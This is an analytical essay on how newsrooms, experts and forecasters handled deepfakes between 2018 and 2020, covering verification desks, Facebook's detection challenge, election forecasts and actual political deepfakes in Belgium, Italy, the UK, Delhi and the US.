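The Wall Street Journal set up the best-known desk that September. Its Media Forensics Committee brought together video, photo, research and news editors under the paper's ethics and research teams, according to *New technology and fake news battlefront*, a reprint from the Foreign Correspondents' Club of Japan (FCCJ). Each of its 21 members was on call to answer reporters' questions about suspicious material. They worked from written criteria and wrote a report after each query (Graham, 2019, *WSJ has 21 people detecting fake videos*). The committee also trained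 other staff, and its organiser, Francesco Marconi, estimated that 120 to 150 Journal journalists had attended sessions (Digiday, *‘A perfect storm’*).

Digiday's *Reuters created a deepfake video to train its journalists against fake news* describes how the agency spent a few days with a specialist production company making a fake video of a broadcaster reading a script, then showed it to about 12 producers. Some of those who knew about the manipulation noticed that the lips didn't match the sound, that the woman looked as if she were lisping when she wasn't, and that she sat unusually still. Producers who hadn't been warned noticed something odd about the audio. The exercise showed the team what to look for, but it doesn't measure how well journalists spot fakes, because the group was small and some of its members were forewarned.

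Hazel Baker, the head of the team, wrote in *Making a ‘deepfake’* (Baker, 2019) that her staff dealt every day with video that had been mislabelled, edited, staged or stripped of its context, and with some that used computer graphics. In December 2019 Thomson Reuters (2019) announced a programme with Facebook to help other newsrooms, and its list of misleading video likewise put recycled and staged footage before deepfakes. Reuters later renamed the team Visual Verification, and it had 15 people around the world by the time its editor gave a workshop that PTS, Taiwan's public broadcaster, wrote up.

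In June 2019, The Washington Post published a public guide to manipulated video. Its fact-checking team led the project, and The Webby Awards' *The Fact Checker's Guide to Manipulated Video* (2020) lists the people who made it. The guide sorted misleading clips by whether the maker had removed the context, edited the footage deceptively or transformed it. It put deepfakes in the last category with older kinds of doctoring, so a reader who used it would have learned that deepfakes were one form of fakery among several.

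Verification desks seem to have had little to do with deepfakes at first. *What the news media is doing to defend against deepfakes* (Digital Content Next, July 2019) reported that Till Daldrup, who ran training at the Wall Street Journal, couldn't name a major national news organisation that a deepfake had fooled. That could mean the desks were catching deepfakes, or that few people were trying to fool newsrooms with them. The desks' skills were also useful for examining real footage. In 2026, GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, described a team at the Minnesota Star Tribune that went through bystander video of two killings frame by frame and contradicted what Trump administration officials had said about them.

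### Deepfakes made by newsrooms

Newsrooms could check claims about what the technology can do by testing it themselves. Kevin Roose of the New York Times tried a face swap on himself in March 2018. In April, BuzzFeed released a video in which Barack Obama appears to insult Trump, until a split screen shows Jordan Peele speaking the lines. Australia's ABC made a fake of Malcolm Turnbull that September, a month after he lost office as prime minister, and Nightline, on the American network ABC, made its own face swap in December. In June 2019 the Mail on Sunday produced a video of the actress Emma Thompson promoting Brexit, which she opposed. Wahl-Jorgensen and Carlson, who collected most of these examples, wondered whether they were partly a gimmick and what effect it had to dwell on things that had not happened.

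When a newsroom makes a passable fake of a politician, it proves that such a fake can be made. But one success leaves most of the practical questions open, since it depended on a particular target, maker and budget.

The voice in BuzzFeed's Obama video is Peele's own impression, which he had performed for years as a comedian. The software therefore did not have to produce the voice, the hardest part. BuzzFeed reported about 56 hours of processing, with help from an effects professional. The video showed that a skilled mimic and a skilled editor could together use a free program to make Obama appear to say things he hadn't said. A hobbyist with neither skill had a much harder job. The Wall Street Journal's Jason Bellini also had help from researchers at Berkeley, who worked with him to transfer a dancer's movements to his own body so that he appeared to dance like Bruno Mars, according to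 an account on StopFake, a Ukrainian fact-checking site.

Ars Technica came closest to measuring what an ordinary person would need to make a deepfake. Lee, a beginner, reported spending two weeks and $552 on one that was good in places and plainly imperfect in others. His account is more useful than a polished clip because it gives a price and a level of skill. But it covers only one attempt, and it may overstate the cost to someone with bad intentions, who could pay a practised maker. The sellers that Ajder and colleagues found charged $30 for a face-swap video, about an eighteenth of what Lee spent, though nobody checked whether their work was better than his.

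No test of this kind could show how likely people were to use deepfakes to deceive others, or why they would. The newsrooms told viewers that their videos were fake, usually within the clip, so the videos couldn't show what would happen if someone released one to deceive people. (Researchers later showed the Obama video to volunteers to see what they believed.) A newsroom's reason for making a fake also tells us little about whether a campaign or a foreign government would make one.

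Adam Schiff, the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, still used several of the clips as evidence about the future when he opened its hearing on 13 June 2019. According to the transcript, *National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and "Deepfakes"* (2019), the first clip he played came from Bloomberg Businessweek, which had cloned a journalist's voice and used it to deceive his mother. The second, from Quartz, showed a performer controlling someone else's head movements. The third was a CNN clip about Farid's research, with Senator Elizabeth Warren's face on the comedian Kate McKinnon, who, Schiff conceded, already looked a lot like Warren. He then asked the committee to imagine a fake video of a candidate taking a bribe in 2020. The clips supported his claim about the tools, but they weren't evidence of whether anyone would use them that way or how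 voters would respond.

Schiff was careful to tell the committee that the Pelosi video was a crude manual edit and not a deepfake, a distinction CBS had muddled. He also said that deepfake tools were accessible to "experts and novices alike", but Deeptrace's survey of the software, published a few months later, only partly supports that claim.

At the same hearing, Jack Clark, then policy director of OpenAI, described a better way to check such claims. He said researchers had been developing the technology in the open for several years, so anyone could have read the papers and code and measured how fast it was improving. He was urging the government to do this, but a newspaper with a research team could have done it too. Repeated measurements would have shown readers how the cost and quality were changing, which a single demonstration can't.

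### The Deepfake Detection Challenge

The claim that nobody could reliably detect deepfakes did get a large public test. David Doermann, who had run the Pentagon's media forensics programme, told the House committee that tools could reliably detect particular kinds of fake, but only because forgers had focused on fooling the eye and had not yet tried to hide other traces of manipulation.

In December 2019, Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge invited competitors to build programs that could detect deepfakes. The company filmed more than 3,000 paid actors and swapped their faces using several methods to make over 100,000 clips. Entrants trained their programs on most of these clips and could check their progress against a public test set. Facebook then ranked the programs on 10,000 unseen clips, half real and half fake, including some from the internet. It had set the test and the scoring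 rule before anyone entered, which left little room to argue afterwards about what counted as success.

More than 2,000 people took part and submitted some 35,000 models. When Facebook announced the results in June 2020, the best score on the public test was about 83% correct. The winner, machine-learning engineer Selim Seferbekov, got about 65% on the unseen clips, where guessing would have scored 50%. His model had ranked only fourth on the public test, so doing well on familiar fakes did not reliably predict doing well on new ones.

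For a platform, 65% accuracy is worse than it sounds, because nearly all uploaded videos are real. If one upload in 1,000 is a deepfake and the detector is right 65% of the time on real and fake videos alike, then out of 100,000 uploads it would catch 65 of the 100 fakes and wrongly flag 34,965 real videos. A moderator would have to look through about 540 flagged videos to find each fake. The pessimists were right about automatic scanning, at least with the methods of 2020.

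The test supports caution about any verdict that rests on detection software alone, including a verdict that a video is genuine. It doesn't support the broader claim that fakes were undetectable, because the programs had only the clip itself, whereas PolitiFact had C-SPAN's recording and the people checking Bongo's address could ask whether he had really had a stroke.

Most of the coverage that Wahl-Jorgensen and Carlson studied was at least a year old when Facebook published the scores. Reporters in 2018 and early 2019 could not have cited them, but they could have asked the experts who called fakes undetectable which detectors had failed, and on which fakes.

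### The experts behind the forecasts

Reporters in 2019 could not yet check forecasts about the 2020 election against C-SPAN footage, so they asked experts and attributed the forecasts to them.

Farid, whom Wahl-Jorgensen and Carlson singled out among the academics reporters relied on, explained how the videos worked and also told audiences what they meant for society. On CNN in January 2019 he said that he didn't know "how you have a democracy" if people can't agree on basic facts. When the altered Pelosi video spread, the Post, the Associated Press and CBS News all quoted him within days, and Axios' *Altered Pelosi video spreading on social media* (2019) took its quotation from the Post. Someone who read all four might have mistaken one expert's view for agreement among several.

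This mattered little for the question of whether someone had slowed the clip, because other people checked that by other means. But Farid also speculated about the future in the same interviews, and nobody else checked those claims. He told the Associated Press that anybody could have made the Pelosi clip, and then asked what would happen "when you get these sophisticated fakes". He told CBS that the clip was low-tech, and then imagined a video of Trump announcing a nuclear launch, with no time to find out whether it was real. In each interview the professor moved from a finding within his field to a guess about politics and war, and reporters attributed both to him in the same way.

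Wahl-Jorgensen and Carlson charge that such sources had an interest in alarm. This is a reasonable suspicion, especially of companies like Deeptrace, which sold protection against deepfakes, but some evidence counts against it. Deeptrace told Mother Jones that it did not think the Gabon video was a deepfake, though saying it was would have been better for business. Farid repeatedly played down the technology in the Pelosi clip and declined to call the Gabon video fake. His lab had worked with Facebook on deepfakes, yet in January 2020 he criticised the company's new ban on them as too "narrowly construed", according to the Counter Extremism Project's *Facebook bans deepfakes, but new policy may not cover controversial Pelosi video* (2020). Publicity may still have influenced these sources without their noticing. But the critics don't test this, for example by comparing the predictions of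 often-quoted experts with those of their less famous colleagues.

Reporters also had good reason to quote the people who knew most. In 2018 only a few researchers had examined many deepfakes, and a reporter who avoided them for fear of their interests would have had to rely on people who knew less. But their expertise didn't cover every question about deepfakes. A forensics specialist can judge whether a video is fake and how quickly the tools are improving, while people who study campaigns and voters are better placed to judge whether a campaign would risk using a deepfake or whether it would change voters' minds. The Post took its "outgunned" headline from Farid, who said that people working on making fake video outnumbered those working on detecting it by 100 to 1. Even if that ratio was exactly right, it described researchers, and applying it to an election would require further assumptions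 about who would use the tools and to what effect.

Reporters sometimes had the facts they needed to put a warning in proportion. The same Post story noted that AI-made videos had "yet to drive their own political scandal in the United States", and Daldrup had told Digital Content Next that he couldn't name a major national news organisation that such a video had fooled. These statements were the closest thing available to a track record for deepfakes. Headlines tended to be more alarming. Nieman Lab's *What should newsrooms do about deepfakes?* (November 2019), in which three researchers argued that the dangers were overblown, opened with a list of alarming headlines from the Times, the Journal and the Post.

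Some people who verified video for a living were less worried about deepfakes than the headlines suggested. At a 2020 journalism conference that ISOJ transcribed, the moderator of the verification panel said, "I'm not losing sleep over the threat of deepfakes right now", and worried more about people dismissing real events as fakes. The moderator thought one benefit of the obsession was that the "sexy name" had made everybody take manipulated images seriously, but also warned that the technology could put everyone "in really serious trouble by 2022".

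## What was predicted about elections, and by whom?

Most people who warned about deepfakes and elections in 2018 and 2019 gave neither a date nor an event to look for later. The conference moderator who predicted "really serious trouble by 2022" at least named a year, and the clearest exception was a bet over cocktails. The people who expected little to happen were generally more precise than those who raised the alarm.

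### Warnings of a last-minute fake

In February 2018 Aviv Ovadya, a technologist who had warned about online misinformation before the 2016 election, told BuzzFeed News that new tools for faking audio and video could help cause an "infocalypse". He worried that forged recordings might start a conflict between countries, and about "reality apathy", in which people stop trying to work out what is true.

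Later that month two law professors, Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron (2018), applied the worry to elections in *Deepfakes*, a post on the national security site Lawfare. They listed nine "terrifying possibilities", including an audio clip, released on the eve of an election, that appears to reveal a candidate's crimes.

Chesney and Citron developed the idea in *Deep Fakes*, a law review article they posted online in July 2018. It described elections as "decisional chokepoints", short periods in which people make decisions they can't take back. An attacker has to release the fake early enough for it to spread but too late for the victim to refute it before people vote. Chesney and Citron compared this to a sports draft. If a compromising video of a player appears just as the draft begins, cautious teams will choose someone else, and proving the video false a week later won't change their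 picks.

Their real example was the French presidential election of 2017, in which Russian hackers stole documents from Emmanuel Macron's campaign, altered some and released them in bulk. The professors gave four main reasons why the operation failed. It was easy to trace, Macron's team had planted false documents in its own files to confuse the thieves, the altered documents weren't damaging enough, and the release left time for a rebuttal. They suggested that the Russians could have used a shocking fake video of Macron instead. But a convincing video would have fixed only the lack of damaging material.

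Chesney and Citron thought would-be attackers lacked the means more than the motive. They wrote in *Deep Fakes* that as the tools spread, well-made and well-timed fakes were "bound to tip an outcome sooner or later", but they gave no date. Their forecast that the tools would spread held up well, since Deeptrace found cheap deepfake services on sale within a year.

Politicians soon described similar dangers. Senator Marco Rubio, a Florida Republican on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told the Associated Press that a well-timed fake could create "real chaos and instability on the eve of an election". The 3 July 2018 story appears in ISPR's *Presence and deepfake video* (2018). Rubio imagined fake videos of an American politician using a racial slur or taking a bribe, of a soldier massacring civilians, of an official admitting to a secret plan, and of a leader warning of imminent disaster.

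All five scenes closely resemble examples in the list that Chesney and Citron had published in February. In September, Fortune (2018) asked readers to imagine soldiers committing war crimes and a presidential candidate molesting children. The bribe example came up again in June 2019, when Representative Adam Schiff opened the House hearing on deepfakes, where Citron was a witness. The examples are fairly obvious, so the overlap doesn't prove that anyone copied anyone, but it is a reason not to count them as four independent judgements.

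Rubio also had a real example from 2009, when the US embassy in Moscow complained about a fake sex video that it said was meant to damage one of its diplomats. The case supports his view that hostile states have a motive, but the video's makers did not need deepfakes.

In the same story, Hany Farid, then at Dartmouth College, expected Americans to "start to see this content" in the 2018 midterms and the 2020 election, and Andrew Grotto, a security fellow at Stanford, said that within a year or two people would find it very hard to tell a real video from a fake one. Grotto also thought governments would find the technology irresistible for disinformation.

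Senator Ben Sasse, a Nebraska Republican, introduced a bill against malicious deepfakes in December 2018, but it expired at the end of that year. He warned that the technology could "destroy human lives", upset financial markets and set off wars. *Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections* (Meneses, 2021), a study of why the feared fakes did not appear, lists this among the warnings about 2020, although the words it quotes don't mention an election. It dates the warning to 2019 but cites a news story from 2018.

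In early June 2019 Axios reported that the 2020 presidential campaigns weren't ready for deepfakes. A reporter could check that by asking the campaigns what they had planned, but the importance of their being unprepared depended on a forecast that someone would use deepfakes against them.

Schiff came closest to making that forecast. He told the House Intelligence Committee on 13 June that deepfakes could disrupt entire campaigns, including the presidential campaign. He urged social media companies to write their policies immediately rather than in 2021, "after viral deepfakes have polluted the 2020 elections". In *News From Washington*, a column for a local California newspaper, he warned against waiting for "the first deepfake attack of the 2020 election", though he described his examples as worst cases. He had asked the committee to think ahead to "2020 and beyond", but the CBS News headline,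 *Schiff says deepfakes present "nightmarish" scenario for 2020*, mentioned only 2020.

It is hard to judge whether Schiff was right, because he was asking the companies to prevent the attack. A quiet election could mean either that they had acted or that there had been little to fear.

Citron began her own testimony with harm that had already happened. In April 2018, someone put the face of the Indian investigative journalist Rana Ayyub into a pornographic video after she published a controversial article. The video spread across social media and WhatsApp, along with her home address and rape threats, and she more or less had to go offline. Ayyub wrote about government corruption and the persecution of religious minorities, so the deepfake was arguably political as well as pornographic. The case was much better evidence of what attackers would do than the imagined election videos, and it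 suggested that they might target a critic before a candidate.

### The 2018 wager

In June 2018 the magazine IEEE Spectrum reported that researchers were betting on whether, by the end of the year, someone would make a deepfake of a political candidate that got more than two million views before anyone debunked it. The law scholar Rebecca Crootof was among those who bet that this would happen. Tim Hwang, who ran an initiative on the ethics and governance of AI at Harvard and MIT, bet against it. The winners would get cocktails. Climateer Investing's *Researchers wager on a possible Deepfake video scandal* (2018) reproduces much of the IEEE Spectrum story.

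The terms were good for a bet over drinks, because they specified the kind of person, the kind of fake, the size of the audience and the deadline. BuzzFeed's Obama video couldn't count, however many people watched it, because Obama wasn't a candidate and the clip revealed that it was fake. The terms didn't specify, for example, how to add up views on different sites or whether one sceptical post would count as debunking. They also covered only how many people saw a fake, and two million people could watch a clip without any of them changing their vote.

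The audience threshold was realistic, since the slowed-down Pelosi video easily exceeded it. But the video was a cheapfake and appeared almost five months after the deadline.

Those who predicted "no" were right. Hwang wrote in December that deepfakes had not appeared in the midterms. Metaculus, a site where users give probabilities for future events, had asked whether a deepfake video about a national U.S. political candidate would get at least two million views. The 81 people who answered gave a combined forecast of 20%, with a range of 10% to 25%, and the site closed the question with the answer "No".

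The Brier score measures how far a forecast was from what happened. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. The crowd scored

$$(0.20 - 0)^2 = 0.04$$

whereas someone who had said 50% would have scored 0.25. People who bet one drink against another at even odds presumably think they have at least an even chance, though some may have joined in for fun.

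If a typical "yes" bettor thought the chance was 60%, that person gave "No" a 40% chance, while the Metaculus crowd gave it 80%. The actual result, "No", was therefore twice as likely under the crowd's forecast as under the bettor's. That is modest evidence in the sceptics' favour, but it would take several more questions like this one to show that they understood the subject better.

The two camps also disagreed less than the bet suggests. According to ISPR's summary of the IEEE Spectrum story, even people in the "no" camp said that a scandal would happen eventually. Hwang could see the financial interest in using the technology and wondered, "why haven't we seen it yet?"

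### Forecasters who expected little

By 13 December 2018, Hwang was betting that deepfakes would not make "a significant appearance" in the 2020 elections either. He published this prediction in Undark's *How Worried Should We Be About Deepfakes* (2018).

Hwang's main argument was that "propagandists are pragmatists" who want to spread as much disinformation as possible for as little money as possible. The Russian operation of 2016 had mostly used simple techniques, and the White House had just shown with the Acosta clip that speeding up a video could be enough. Deepfakes needed data, computing power and expertise, and gave the propagandist little in return. Chesney and Citron thought that attackers wanted deepfakes but couldn't yet make them well, while Hwang thought that most had no reason to bother.

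Hwang also argued that detection was improving along with the fakes, that a deepfake still needed a human to invent a believable story around it, and that fact-checkers could check that story and find witnesses even when they couldn't judge the video. He thought news coverage was putting the public on guard.

Hwang's point about detection looks weak in hindsight, because the programs in Facebook's contest did poorly on unseen clips. His point about fact-checking was stronger, and PolitiFact's investigation of the Pelosi clip followed much the method he described. Cost was a good argument in 2018, but he admitted it would weaken as prices fell. He still wasn't worried, because he thought why people believe false stories mattered more than how the stories are made. That may be right about disinformation in general, but it doesn't show that cheap, convincing fakes would make no difference.

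Four days later Poynter (2018) published similar advice for fact-checkers. It predicted that "crude, rough-and-ready deception will remain the norm" and that deepfakes would for the moment be a tool for states and other rich organisations. It also suggested that the first fakes would show public figures, because there is so much footage of them, in routine settings such as press conferences. The reasoning is so close to Hwang's that the two articles hardly count as separate opinions. The same is true of Rubio's scenarios and the law professors'.

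Poynter was probably right about crude deception but wrong about who would use deepfakes. By mid-2019 amateurs were making thousands of them, almost all pornographic.

Another sceptical piece, Techdirt's *Deep Fakes* (January 2019), traced the fear to a mistaken belief that the technology was fundamentally new, and pointed to deceptions going back to a fake camp that Hannibal built. Russell Brandom, a technology journalist whom Meneses quotes, argued that year that an AI-made video might trigger a platform's automatic filters, while ordinary editing and plain lies would not, so "why take the risk?" In September 2019 Britt Paris and Joan Donovan, of the research institute Data & Society, ranked manipulated media by how much skill and money each kind took. Deepfakes were at the expensive end, while almost anyone could make cheapfakes.

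The security firm Nisos made the most useful of the sceptical forecasts about a year before the 2020 vote. In a report on the illicit trade in synthetic media, it said it did not expect "widespread deepfake use in disinformation campaigns" in the near term, explicitly including the 2020 election cycle. Meneses calls this "a clear minority opinion". Nisos had studied the market for fakes, which gives better evidence of what people want to buy than a software demonstration does.

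Some sceptics later gave warnings of their own. In a 2020 threat assessment for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Hwang expected crude deepfakes to become easier to misuse as the tools became commonplace, but he saw the greater long-term danger in fakes that skilled groups tailor to a target. The same year, he and Clint Watts, another witness at Schiff's hearing, co-wrote an article headlined "Deepfakes are coming for American Democracy". The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Meme Warfare* (2021) later cited it as an example of alarming headlines that the election did not bear out. By then, Hwang had warned that the threat would grow over the years and had bet against deepfakes playing a big role in 2020. Both positions can be reasonable, but a reader who saw only the headline would have thought he was among the alarmed.

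### The liar's dividend

Chesney and Citron also predicted a harm that doesn't require anyone to make a deepfake. In their February 2018 Lawfare post, they wrote that people might become more willing to disbelieve true but unwelcome facts, because they could always say that the evidence was fake. In the July article they called this the liar's dividend, the advantage a person gains by dismissing a genuine recording as fake once the public knows that fakes exist.

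Suppose someone publishes a real recording of a politician saying something disgraceful. If few people have heard of deepfakes, the politician can hardly deny it. Once everybody knows that software can imitate a voice, the denial becomes believable, especially to supporters who want it to be true. *Deep Fakes* adds that this dividend grows "in proportion to success in educating the public". By this theory, each news story or law professor's warning that taught people about deepfakes made the lie a little easier.

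Others had the same worry. The Associated Press story of July 2018 mentioned that people might dismiss real footage of an atrocity to score political points. Jeff Clune, an AI researcher whom ISPR quotes, feared that people would lose all trust in images, and that no video of police brutality or a chemical attack could then move the public to demand change. Schiff used the law professors' term in his opening statement less than a year after they posted the article.

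Their prediction conflicts with Hwang's argument that coverage would protect people by making them suspicious of fake videos. Keir Giles, a British specialist on Russia, went further. He called deepfakes the "dog that never barked" and argued that the public had heard so much about them that nobody would be fooled. Stanford CIS's *All's Clear for Deepfakes* describes and disputes both men's views. Both sides assume that coverage makes people more suspicious, but they disagree about whether people then doubt the right videos. Researchers could test this by telling some volunteers about deepfakes and then showing them both real and fake clips. Researchers later ran experiments on the liar's dividend.

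Gabon provided only a partial example within six months. The liar's dividend goes to the person a recording would embarrass, but in Gabon the president's opponents called his video fake, and he gained nothing from the claim.

### Which forecasts could anyone test?

Some of these forecasts were precise enough to test, some were vague, and some were about trust in evidence. The table lists them by date.

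| Date | Forecaster | Event | Deadline | Group, and how far anyone could test it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2018 | Ovadya | People give up on telling true from false | None | Trust: no measure given |
| June 2018 | "Yes" camp in the wager | Deepfake of a candidate passes 2 million views before anyone debunks it | End of 2018 | Precise: yes |
| 3 July 2018 | Rubio | A fake could cause chaos on the eve of an election | None | Vague: no |
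| 3 July 2018 | Farid | Deepfakes start to appear in US elections | Votes of 2018 and 2020 | Fairly precise: yes, but one clip might be enough |
| 3 July 2018 | Grotto | People find real and fake video really hard to tell apart | About July 2020 | Fairly precise: yes, with an agreed set of videos |
| July 2018 | Chesney and Citron | A well-timed fake tips an election | "Sooner or later" | Vague: it can come true but can't fail |
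| July 2018 | Chesney and Citron | Liars escape blame by calling real recordings fake | None | Trust: partly, by experiment |
| December 2018 | Sasse | Deepfakes could ruin lives, upset markets and start wars | None | Vague: no |
| 13 December 2018 | Hwang | No significant appearance in US elections | 2020 | Fairly precise: yes, apart from "significant" |
| 13 June 2019 | Schiff | Viral deepfakes pollute the elections unless platforms act | 2020 | Vague: hardly, since it depends on the response |
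| Late 2019 | Nisos | No widespread use in disinformation campaigns | 2020 election cycle | Fairly precise: yes, apart from "widespread" |

The table makes the forecasts look more precise than the coverage was, because it includes nearly everyone who gave a date. The eleven warnings that Meneses collected are more typical. Six of them, including those by Rubio, Sasse and Citron, describe only what "could" happen. Three more depend on a condition or have no time limit, such as the claim that democracies will be at a disadvantage if deepfakes become common. Schiff describes a scenario and pleads for action. The writer Nina Schick makes a firm prediction about 2020, but it concerns the "corrupt information ecosystem" as a whole. None of the eleven predicts an event that an outsider could have checked after the vote. Meneses chose them to show how worried people were, so they aren't a random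 sample, but the press scenarios that Wahl-Jorgensen and Carlson collected also lack checkable events.

Someone who says "could" may be right and still give the reader little information. Rubio's statement is compatible with a 1% chance of chaos and with a 90% chance. Even a 1% chance may be good reason for a senator to act, since a stolen election would be a disaster and he has to write laws before it happens, but a voter reading the interview couldn't tell which figure he had in mind. In the stories described here, reporters didn't ask the forecasters for a number.

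Another problem with Chesney and Citron's claim about tipping an election is that they predict only that a fake will succeed if it is good enough and timed well enough. The claim would also be hard to confirm. In a race decided by 10,000 votes, a fake would have to make just over 5,000 people switch sides, or about 2.5% of the voters who saw it if 200,000 did. An investigator would need to know who saw the clip before voting and how they would otherwise have voted, and view counts don't show either.

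Even forecasts with a date could be too vague to be proved wrong. John Villasenor, of the Brookings Institution, told an interviewer quoted by Motionographer that deepfakes would be "a feature of the 2020 elections in some way". In a survey that Meneses cites, 42% of people thought it very or extremely likely that deepfakes would be used to mislead voters in 2020, and a single clip on an obscure page would have proved them right. The sceptics' forecasts were vague too, since neither Hwang nor Nisos said how many clips or views would count. If one deepfake of a candidate had drawn half a million views in October 2020, Villasenor, Hwang and Nisos could all have claimed to be right.

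## What role did deepfakes play in the elections of 2018 to 2020?

Only a handful of political deepfakes appeared during the elections of 2018 to 2020, and several of those came from people warning about deepfakes.

### Belgium and the US midterms, 2018

In May 2018, a month after BuzzFeed's Obama video, the Flemish socialist party sp.a posted a video in which Donald Trump appears to urge Belgians to leave the Paris climate agreement. The party wanted people to sign a petition for stronger climate policy. Its political director, Jan Cornillie, told Poynter (2018) that the idea was "to use a bad guy to promote a good cause".

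The party labelled the video as fake, but the label was easy to miss. The fake Trump ends by calling climate change fake, "just like this video". Schenk (2018), in *Belgian Social Democrat Party Uses Faked Trump Video In Climate Change Campaign*, noted that the Dutch subtitles had stopped by then and that the volume dropped for that line. BuzzFeed News' *A Belgian Political Party Is Circulating A Trump Deepfake Video* reported 20,000 views early on. By 6 June the total on Facebook and Twitter had passed 100,000, several of the top commenters had believed the speech was real, and party staff were replying to correct them. The only reported effect was the party's own statement that more people had visited the petition, and it gave no figure.

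The video may not have been a deepfake. Cornillie and reporters called it one, but Conner Rousseau, the party's head of social media, told Poynter that he had made it in a few hours with After Effects, an ordinary visual effects program. If he used nothing else, the supposed first deepfake by a political party was a cheapfake, meaning a fake made without AI.

The US midterms followed on 6 November. InformationWeek's *AI-Built Deepfake Videos Did Not Alter the Election*, a column by Gary Grossman of the public relations firm Edelman, found no credible evidence that deepfakes made a difference. Grossman relied on news coverage rather than a study of his own, but his conclusion agrees with the "No" on the Metaculus question. Neither source rules out an obscure deepfake in a minor race.

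The fake that mattered in the week of the 2018 midterms was a speeded-up clip of Jim Acosta, which the White House shared the day after the election. It came too late to affect the vote, but the White House used it to help justify suspending Acosta's press credentials. No deepfake in the elections of 2018 to 2020 had an effect as easy to document.

### An Italian satire, September 2019

On 23 September 2019 the Italian satirical programme *Striscia la notizia* broadcast what looked like off-air footage of Matteo Renzi, a former prime minister who had just left the Democratic Party to found his own. *Can you believe your eyes?*, in the Financial Times, describes a technician ducking into the shot to check the sound before Renzi begins, which makes the recording look accidental. Renzi then makes an obscene arm gesture at the prime minister, Giuseppe Conte, among others.

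Blitz Quotidiano, an Italian news site, thought the face was not especially well done but that an inattentive viewer could have taken it for real. According to an account that Meneses quotes, many people who saw the clip online did take it for real, and there was public outrage. Television viewers had the programme's reputation for satire as a clue, but people who saw only the clip on social media did not. Michele Anzaldi, a member of parliament from Renzi's party, asked the authorities to set rules for such videos. Italy wasn't holding a national election, and nobody seems to have measured whether the clip hurt Renzi.

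### The United Kingdom, December 2019

On 12 November 2019, a month before the British general election, the artist Bill Posters and the think tank Future Advocacy released deepfakes in which Boris Johnson and Jeremy Corbyn, the leaders of the two main parties, endorse each other for prime minister. The press release, Bill Posters' *'Deep Fakes' of UK Politicians Call for Policies to Combat Misinformation* (2019), describes them as the first deepfakes of political candidates to come out during a live election. It thanks an impressionist, Darren Altman, and staff of Canny, the company whose software produced the Zuckerberg video.

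In both videos, the fake politician reveals the trick and warns viewers about unregulated technology. Posters listed eleven news outlets that covered the project but gave no viewing figures. Joe Galvin of the social media news agency Storyful said that the only people making deepfakes at that point were those warning about them (Gallagher, 2019, *UK election suggests disinformation spread by politicians may be a bigger threat*).

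The Conservative Party had spread a misleading clip made with a simple edit. On 5 November it posted part of an interview from the breakfast programme *Good Morning Britain*. The presenter Piers Morgan had asked Keir Starmer, Labour's spokesman on Brexit, why the European Union would give Labour a good deal, and Starmer had answered at once. The party's version replaced his answer with footage of him listening to the question, so he appears to stare silently for five seconds before the clip ends. A BBC journalist, Daniel Sandford, spotted the difference, and the programme published the two versions side by side, according to First Draft's *UK General Election 2019* (2019). The party's chairman said they had shortened the clip because Starmer's answers "rambled on".

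Full Fact's *This footage of Keir Starmer being interviewed on Good Morning Britain* rated the clip as incorrect on the day it appeared, when people had already retweeted it hundreds of times. Full Fact's later check, *This video has been edited to make Keir Starmer appear confused*, found that Facebook users had shared a video containing the edit thousands of times. The Conservatives won 365 seats, but we can't tell from that result whether the clip gained them any votes.

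Observers also disagreed about whether the campaign was unusually dishonest. Will Moy, who ran Full Fact, told Gallagher that candidates had been the biggest source of disinformation and that deception on this scale was new. John Rentoul, a political commentator at the Independent, thought people were exaggerating and had forgotten how politicians have always behaved. Neither man thought deepfakes had made the difference.

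### Delhi, February 2020

The videos of Manoj Tiwari come closest to the scenario Chesney and Citron had described, in which a fake appears just before a vote and nobody exposes it in time. Tiwari led the Delhi branch of the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), India's ruling party. The day before the city voted on 8 February, two 44-second videos of him circulated on WhatsApp, one in English and one in Haryanvi, a dialect that many of the city's migrant workers speak. In both he appeared to attack Delhi's chief minister, Arvind Kejriwal, and ask people to vote for the BJP, but he had recorded neither speech.

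VICE's *We've Just Seen the First Use of Deepfakes in an Indian Election* (2020) revealed the Manoj Tiwari deepfakes on 18 February, ten days after the vote. The Ideaz Factory, a political communications firm, said it had trained a lip-sync program on Tiwari's speeches. A dubbing artist imitated his voice because, the firm admitted, its software couldn't yet synthesise one. ThePrint's *Why the Manoj Tiwari deepfakes should have India deeply worried* (2020) reported that the fakes were based on a real video of Tiwari defending a citizenship law and carried no disclaimer.

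The videos conveyed the BJP's real message but misrepresented Tiwari, who appeared to have taken the trouble to speak the voter's language. Neelkant Bakshi, a BJP official, told VICE that housewives had found this heartening. The firm's strategist, Sagar Vishnoi, argued in The Logical Indian's *Manoj Tiwari's Fabricated Video Was Not 'Deepfake', But Definitely Fake* that the word "deepfake" applied only to malicious uses of the technology, and called the work "merely very good lip sync". He conceded that the video should have had a disclaimer.

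Bakshi's account changed within days. He had told VICE that deepfakes helped the campaign reach more people "like never before". A day after the story came out, he said the party had shared the videos only as a pilot, and on 21 February he told ThePrint that the Delhi BJP was a "victim of this technology". India's Election Commission didn't know what to do about the videos, according to the headline of BOOM's *BJP's deepfake videos create row, EC unclear how to respond*.

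The figure that made the case famous also came from Bakshi, who said the videos had gone to 5,800 WhatsApp groups and reached about 15 million people. VICE attributed this to him. The Hindu reported, without attribution, that the videos "were sent to 15 million voters", even though simple arithmetic casts doubt on the number. WhatsApp limited a group to 256 members at the time, so 5,800 full groups with no members in common would have held

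$$5{,}800 \times 256 = 1{,}484{,}800$$

people, a tenth of the figure. Members could have forwarded the videos, but WhatsApp's encryption means that the party could not have counted the people they reached. Reporters had checked whether the videos were fake, and then several outlets repeated the party's boast about their reach.

Dawn's *BJP shared deepfake video during Delhi elections* reported that Kejriwal's party won 62 of the 70 seats and concluded that the BJP's efforts had failed. The videos didn't win the BJP the election, but nobody measured whether they swayed any Haryanvi speakers.

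### The United States, 2020

On 1 October, a month before the presidential election, NPR's *Where are the deepfakes in this presidential election?* (2020) reported that deepfakes had not arrived, though the researchers NPR interviewed still expected them. The one notable exception was a video of Joe Biden sticking out his tongue, which President Trump himself had tweeted. It made Biden look silly but did not show him doing anything as serious as taking a bribe. Lindsay Gorman, a technology specialist at the Alliance for Securing Democracy, said the video was made with deep learning and that she would class it as a deepfake.

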